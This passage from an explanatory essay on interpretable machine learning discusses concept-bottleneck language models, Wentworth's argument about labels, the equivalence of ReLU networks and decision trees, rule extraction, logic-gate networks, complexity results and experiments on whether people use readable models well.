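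If these results hold up, this approach requires a far smaller sacrifice than weight-sparse models do, but much less of the model is readable. The concept module contains only 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to a transformer that nobody can read. A user can see that "football" raised the score for "penalty" but not how the model detected football. The neural-backed decision trees for images have the same limitation, since only their last step is readable. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

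Their formula also remains correct if a concept has the wrong name. They give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. The formula would still give the concept's exact contribution to the score, even though the label is incomplete. This is the same leakage problem the bird models had. More accurate concepts don't rule it out, particularly because an automatic annotator supplied the labels.

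*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using a tree structure throughout a language model. The method would copy the layers of GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, into a tree with random splits, then train the splits. Each branch would handle one kind of text, and people could inspect, remove or retrain a bad branch. The post reports no results for language, only that related code worked on simple tabular data.

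The proposal's author guesses that researchers may soon be able to understand a 500,000-parameter piece of a network. Steerling-8B would consist of 16,000 pieces of that size. The 300-trillion-parameter model that the author imagines would have 600 million, so the proposal also depends on making the model about 1,000 times smaller. Copying makes this harder because the number of branches doubles at each split. The author hopes lower branches can be smaller because they process less varied text, which is plausible but untested.

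### Is this worth funding?

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for researchers seeking AI safety grants, includes more transparent architectures among its 21 research areas. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, called the topic promising in the abstract, but set a high bar for proposals and encouraged applicants with another option to take it. It said the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". The funder also said it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones.

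Under the guide, projects can start with toy models but should eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which is weak by current standards. The Transformer Programs described here are far less capable than that, since they sort short strings and classify sentences. The weight-sparse models predict only Python code, so they are hard to compare with a general model. Steerling-8B almost certainly meets the requirement if its reported scores are right, but a larger part of its computation remains unreadable than in the other models. The funder also wants evidence of better understanding, and doesn't count rewriting a component in another notation as enough.

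These results mostly support the warning. Friedman and colleagues could write better programs by hand than their training method could find, and three years later Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty. The weight-sparse models are a partial exception, because they led to a correct prediction about how ordinary transformers fail. The funder had allowed for this kind of benefit when it argued that simple models can be worth studying as stand-ins for opaque ones.

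A more hopeful view is that readable models don't need to match the best general ones. In 2026, a researcher who works on tensor networks proposed choosing models by how much is at stake. Banks, hospitals and electricity grids would use narrow models that people can understand, while general black boxes would do low-stakes work such as some programming and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Networks for medical images often have only 10 to 150 million parameters, so even a readable version ten times less efficient might be practical. If such models existed, regulators could also require them. The US Congress did something similar for mammography in 1992, when it made accreditation compulsory five years after radiologists had introduced a voluntary scheme.

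This extends Rudin's argument about courts and loans to tasks for which no equally accurate readable model exists yet. Using more computation where mistakes are serious is sensible, but the factor of ten is an assumption about future models. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers need 10 to 100 times more computation than that factor allows. In some of the examples, the stakes also matter less than whether anyone can check the output. A computer-verified proof is safe to use even when the stakes are high, but few people can check a black box's reading of an X-ray.

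The researcher hopes to build the narrow models from tensor networks, which compute mainly by multiplying and adding arrays of numbers, making them easier to analyse mathematically. The researcher estimates that a transformer of this kind takes at most 15% more time than an ordinary one, but this covers only the change in architecture. The researcher acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to find readable parts in such a model. Finding them may require further restrictions, which could make the model slower.

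## Whether readable structure amounts to understanding

Steerling-8B's concept "football" would add just as much to the score for "penalty" if its developers had named it "X417". John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses this kind of observation in his 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* to dispute the common belief that models built from logic, probabilities or causal diagrams are interpretable and neural networks aren't.

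### What remains without the names

Wentworth's example is a causal diagram about a wet pavement. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. Replacing the diagram's labels with random strings changes no calculation's result, but a reader can no longer tell that the diagram is about pavements. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

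His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
2. A model's calculations don't depend on the names of its parts, so a name is no evidence that a part corresponds to anything.
3. Without the names, finding out whether a node in a causal diagram represents trees is as hard as finding this out for a unit in a neural network.
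4. So models made of logic or probabilities are no more interpretable than neural networks.

Earlier examples support the second premise. In the bird models, scores for wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head, and an image tree sent most pictures of an empty seashore down its "vehicle" branch. Wentworth suggests that unlabelled networks may have an advantage because they have no names that people could mistake for knowledge.

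The conclusion is too strong, though. One commenter on the post points out that a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 for the same problem. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the difference would hardly matter, because nobody could understand either model. The commenter would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

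Without names, the loan tree from the first section outputs 0 if A is at least 2, outputs 0 if B is below 30, and outputs 1 otherwise. A reader could still predict its output for any input and would know that B makes no difference once A reaches 2, but wouldn't know that the model was about loans. In Lipton's terms, the tree is still simulatable but no longer decomposable. Wentworth's first premise covers only decomposability, so his argument leaves out simulatability, which is an advantage of small models.

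Another commenter argues that structure is useful even in large models. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference, a standard way of updating probabilities, on a huge diagram of unlabeled nodes, they would consider this a major advance even without knowing what the nodes meant. Someone who builds the model as such a diagram knows from the start that it works this way.

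A third objection is that Wentworth compares models people designed with models that learned their own parts. The person who drew the pavement diagram decided what "rain" would mean before doing any calculations. Someone could design a small neural network the same way, by choosing a meaning for each unit and setting the weights by hand. *Editable XAI* (2026) does something similar by converting a decision tree written by a user into a network with a matching structure. The user knows what the network's parts stand for, having chosen them. This suggests that the important difference is whether a person or a training procedure chose the parts, not whether the result is a diagram or a network.

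Large designed systems can stay understandable too. A commenter mentions the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software, and an epidemic simulator. No one person can keep every detail of these systems in mind, but people wrote them piece by piece and can look up what each piece does. It's less clear that a learned program of the same size would be understandable in this way. Someone would have to describe its parts in words, and another commenter doubts that anyone could do this for all the intuitions a leading physicist uses.

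### Models that escape the argument

The column names in a model of tabular data come from outside the model. A column called "missed payments" has that meaning because a bank counted missed payments. If someone renamed it "V17", a clerk could recover the meaning from the bank's records without studying the model. Decision trees, rule lists and additive models that use only such columns have no other parts that need interpreting, since each threshold or curve refers to a column. Wentworth's argument is therefore only a weak objection to the three-rule list from Broward County.

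The names can be wrong, but a reader can check them against the records, as Caruana and colleagues did with the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data.

Models with learned intermediate parts don't have this protection. They include the image trees, the prototype networks, the concept bottlenecks and the Transformer Program that put "Saturday" and "match" in the same category. A name for one of these parts is a hypothesis about what the part does. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by covering a bird's wing to see whether the score for "red wing" changes, or by checking the prediction that a very long nested list will confuse a language model.

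For a related reason, Open Philanthropy told grant applicants that translating a model into a new notation isn't enough, whether the notation is natural language, a Bayes net (a diagram of probabilities like Wentworth's) or a boolean circuit. A matrix multiplication can be written in natural language as "Multiply the first input by 0.31, subtract 1.2 times the second, and continue for another 500 inputs", but this explains no more than the numbers do. A conversion is useful if it makes the model shorter or lets people make predictions they couldn't easily make before.

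### Every ReLU network is already a tree

A ReLU, the max(0, z) unit from the neural additive models, has a graph made of two straight pieces. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that any network whose units have such piecewise-linear graphs is exactly equivalent to a decision tree, so the tree's fidelity is 100%. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Aytekin concludes that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the black-box view of them is obsolete.

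We can do the conversion by hand for a network with two hidden units. Let x be an applicant's income in thousands and m the number of missed payments:

- h₁ = max(0, x − 20m − 10)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 50)
- score = h₁ − 0.5 · h₂ − 15

A score above zero predicts repayment, and the network is right about all eight loan applicants. Each of the two hidden units is either on or off, so the tree has two questions, one for each unit. Once we know both answers, we can replace each max(0, …) with zero or the expression inside it, which leaves a simple formula.

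| Is x − 20m above 10? | Is x above 50? | Score | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −15 | Ben, Dev |
| no | yes | 10 − 0.5x | none |
| yes | no | x − 20m − 25 | Ada, Carla, Ema |
| yes | yes | 0.5x − 20m | Farid, Grace, Hugo |

Grace earns 60 thousand and missed two payments, so she belongs in the last row. Her score is 30 − 40 = −10, the same as the network's 10 − 5 − 15. The score is always negative in the first two rows, so the second question is unnecessary after a "no" to the first, and three leaves are enough.

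This tree is readable, but each hidden unit adds a question and can double the number of leaves. Ten units give up to 1,024 leaves. In a deeper network, a unit in the second layer takes its inputs from the first, so its question also changes from branch to branch. Aytekin notes that a layer with 64 filters, an ordinary size for an image network, gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion.

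Many of these leaves may be empty or unnecessary. With only two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a line across a flat map, and ten lines divide a map into at most 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations of ten units. Aytekin trained a small network to compute x² and reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. But this saving depends on having few inputs. An image network has thousands of inputs, so 64 units can produce all 2⁶⁴ combinations.

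Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, formally prove the equivalence. They write that computing the tree allows people to fully comprehend the network's overall behaviour. But they also say that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge, and people cannot read a tree that is too large to store. The paper is more useful for explaining single decisions, since finding one case's region requires only one run of the network. In Grace's region, another thousand of income adds 0.5 to her score and another missed payment subtracts 20. To change the prediction, she would need an income above 80 thousand or one fewer missed payment. These statements are exact for Grace, but Ema is in another region, where another thousand of income adds twice as much to the score.

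The same doubling can help prediction. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) use a network with M units to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, where each question is about a weighted sum of columns. The network is compact because the branches share weights, and it predicted the properties of molecules better than such trees trained in other ways. Writing it out as a tree would mean repeating the shared weights across branches.

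### Extracting rules from a trained network

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts networks into rules instead of trees. The method requires inputs with a limited number of categories. It finds which combinations of input values turn on each unit in the first layer, then combines these conditions layer by layer. In one example, a small network uses colour and size to decide whether a tomato is ripe. The extracted rules classify a tomato as ripe if it is "red and medium" or "red and big", and as unripe otherwise, whereas a person would probably write "red and not small".

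They tested the method on tiny networks, with two hidden layers of six and three units. The table shows how many rules for a "yes" each network produced. The second column gives the number of possible combinations of categories, and the last gives the number of different "yes" cases in the training data, which one could simply memorize.

| Dataset | Possible combinations | Rules in full list | Rules that apply to training data | Cases to memorize |
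|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 1,793 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 344 |
| Nursery admissions | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 6,663 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 414 |

For the census data, the network's nine hidden units become 12,802 rules, about seven times as many as it would take to list the "yes" cases one by one. The list is this long partly because the method always considers the columns in the same order, which splits one rule into several. The full list is unreadable, though it is as accurate as the network, at 85.4%. A decision tree trained on the same data reached 84.3%.

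Lal and Mithal suggest keeping only the rules that apply to at least one example in the training data, and write that this pruning is safe. It seems safe on average, since the shortened lists agree with the networks in 94.5% to 99.2% of test cases. But a reader may most want an explanation when the network is wrong. On the network's mistakes in the nursery data, the shortened list agreed with it only 53.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an ordinary decision tree. In the car data, the shortened list agreed with the network on 53.8% of its mistakes. The discarded rules cover unusual combinations, where the network had little to learn from and was more likely to make a mistake.

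Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, accept from the start that their rules will only approximate a neural network. They evolve rule sets over 200 generations, each time keeping the best of 100 candidates, then combining and altering them. A candidate scores well if it gives the same outputs as the trained network. In one experiment, it also scores better for using fewer conditions. For three medical datasets, they trained the networks on patients with typical measurements and set aside those with extreme values. The table shows accuracy on new typical patients when the typical group covered the middle 90% of the data.

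| Dataset | Network | Rules that imitate it | Average conditions | Rules evolved directly from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 1.9 | 95.7% |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 6.5 | 86.9% |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 13.9 | 70.8% |

Without the reward for brevity, the rule sets for these three tasks had between 73 and 101 conditions on average and were about as accurate, so most of those conditions added little or no accuracy. With the reward, the rule sets are short enough for anyone to read. But rules that Kodavanti and colleagues evolved directly from the patients' records did almost as well, so the network contributed little.

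It's also doubtful whether the rules explain the network. Kodavanti and colleagues report how often the rules are right, not how often they agree with the network, but the difference in accuracy gives a minimum rate of disagreement. When the typical breast-cancer patients covered the middle 80% of the data, the network classified 75.9% of the extreme patients correctly and the short rules 92.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 16.6% of those patients. A hospital might sensibly use the rules in place of the network, but they would be a poor guide to what the network does with unusual patients. When the typical group covered 95% of the data, the network was more accurate than the rules on the extreme patients, at 98.7% compared with 93.0%.

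### A model made entirely of logic gates

The extracted rule lists are long because they translate a network full of decimal numbers. A network made only of logic gates can also be too large to read. Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues introduced such a model in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Each unit receives two yes-or-no inputs and applies one of the 16 possible logic gates, such as "and", "or" or "exactly one of the two".

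During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 gates. The smooth "and" is a product, as in Wang and colleagues' rule sets, and the smooth "or" of a and b is a + b − a · b. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, "and" gives 0.72 and "or" gives 0.98. If the unit gives "and" a weight of 70% and "or" a weight of 30%, its output is 0.80. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and after training each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The result is an ordinary digital circuit, which computers can run very quickly.

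Every step of this circuit has a simple, exact meaning, but a 2024 version by Petersen and other researchers used about 61 million gates to classify roughly 86% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Someone who checked one gate per second without stopping would need almost two years. They would learn that a given gate computes "and", for example, but not what its two inputs stand for. The circuit has both of the problems above, since its intermediate values have no names and there are far too many of them.

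### Questions that are easier to answer for a tree

One might also compare models by how easily a program can answer questions about them, since computers can read far more than people can. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One of its questions is how few inputs would have to change to reverse a prediction.

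In a decision tree, a program can answer this by visiting every leaf with the opposite prediction and counting how many answers on the path to it differ from the applicant's. The loan tree has only one leaf for repayment, which requires fewer than two missed payments and an income of at least 30 thousand. Grace fails the first condition and meets the second, so one change is enough. An applicant with a low income and three missed payments would need two changes. The number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

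For a network, the same problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists. In the following results from Barceló and colleagues, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin.

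| Question about one case | Decision diagram | Single weighted sum | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the prediction? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs settle the prediction, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

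NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are about equally hard, and researchers believe that the classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P contain harder problems. Every question is easier to answer for decision diagrams than for networks. Compared with weighted sums, decision diagrams make counting easier but finding a short reason harder. A finer analysis in the same paper suggests that the questions are easier to answer for shallow networks than for deep ones.

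These results give some support to the common belief that trees are more interpretable than networks, but they don't help anyone who converts a network into a tree. A network with 64 units may become a tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves, and a program that is fast relative to the size of the tree may still need to visit all of them. The results also describe the worst case for a computer, not the difficulty for a person, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

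Even a weighted sum, a one-line formula that most people would call transparent, can be hard to understand as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers whether a set of columns determines the prediction for every possible person. This is easy to check for one person, because a program can set all the other columns to their least favourable values and see whether the prediction changes. To check it for everyone, the program must determine whether any combination of values in the chosen columns brings the total close enough to the threshold for the other columns to matter. This resembles searching a list of numbers for some that add up to a given total, and the paper proves that it is coNP-hard. A computer can still try every combination if there are only a few columns.

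### Experiments with readers

Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction also matters to human readers. *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a 98-question survey about decision trees, answered by 69 people. The trees varied in depth, number of leaves and number of branches at each split. The most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer. A large tree may therefore be fairly easy to use for a case that reaches a leaf near the top, though this doesn't mean the user understands the rest.

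A person may also be able to follow a model without making better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms.

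The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups saw a model with its weights; one group's model used two features and the other's used eight. Two more groups saw the same models as black boxes, without the weights, and the last group had no model. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, and both models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the experiment. Any difference in behaviour between the four groups with a model therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

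After ten practice apartments, participants estimated what the model would predict for each of 12 new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

As expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had much the same results.

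The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harmful effect of seeing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the strange combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the extra bathrooms. They also looked again at the first two experiments and found that the group that saw eight weights had done worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

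People missed the apartment model's mistakes even though the weights were complete and correct and the features had plain names, so the finding is hard to attribute to bad explanations. In HIVE, the networks measured similarity differently from how participants judged it, but the apartment model had no such mismatch.

These participants were members of the public who used one prediction at a time and had little reason to study the model itself. The doctors and researchers who questioned the asthma rule, however, looked through a whole model for anything that contradicted their medical knowledge, and they could change what they found. The apartment experiments didn't test that kind of reading, but they are evidence against assuming that busy hospital staff will catch a readable model's errors if it is simply displayed beside each prediction. A warning that a patient has an unusual combination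 of findings might help the staff more, and it would work equally well with a black box.
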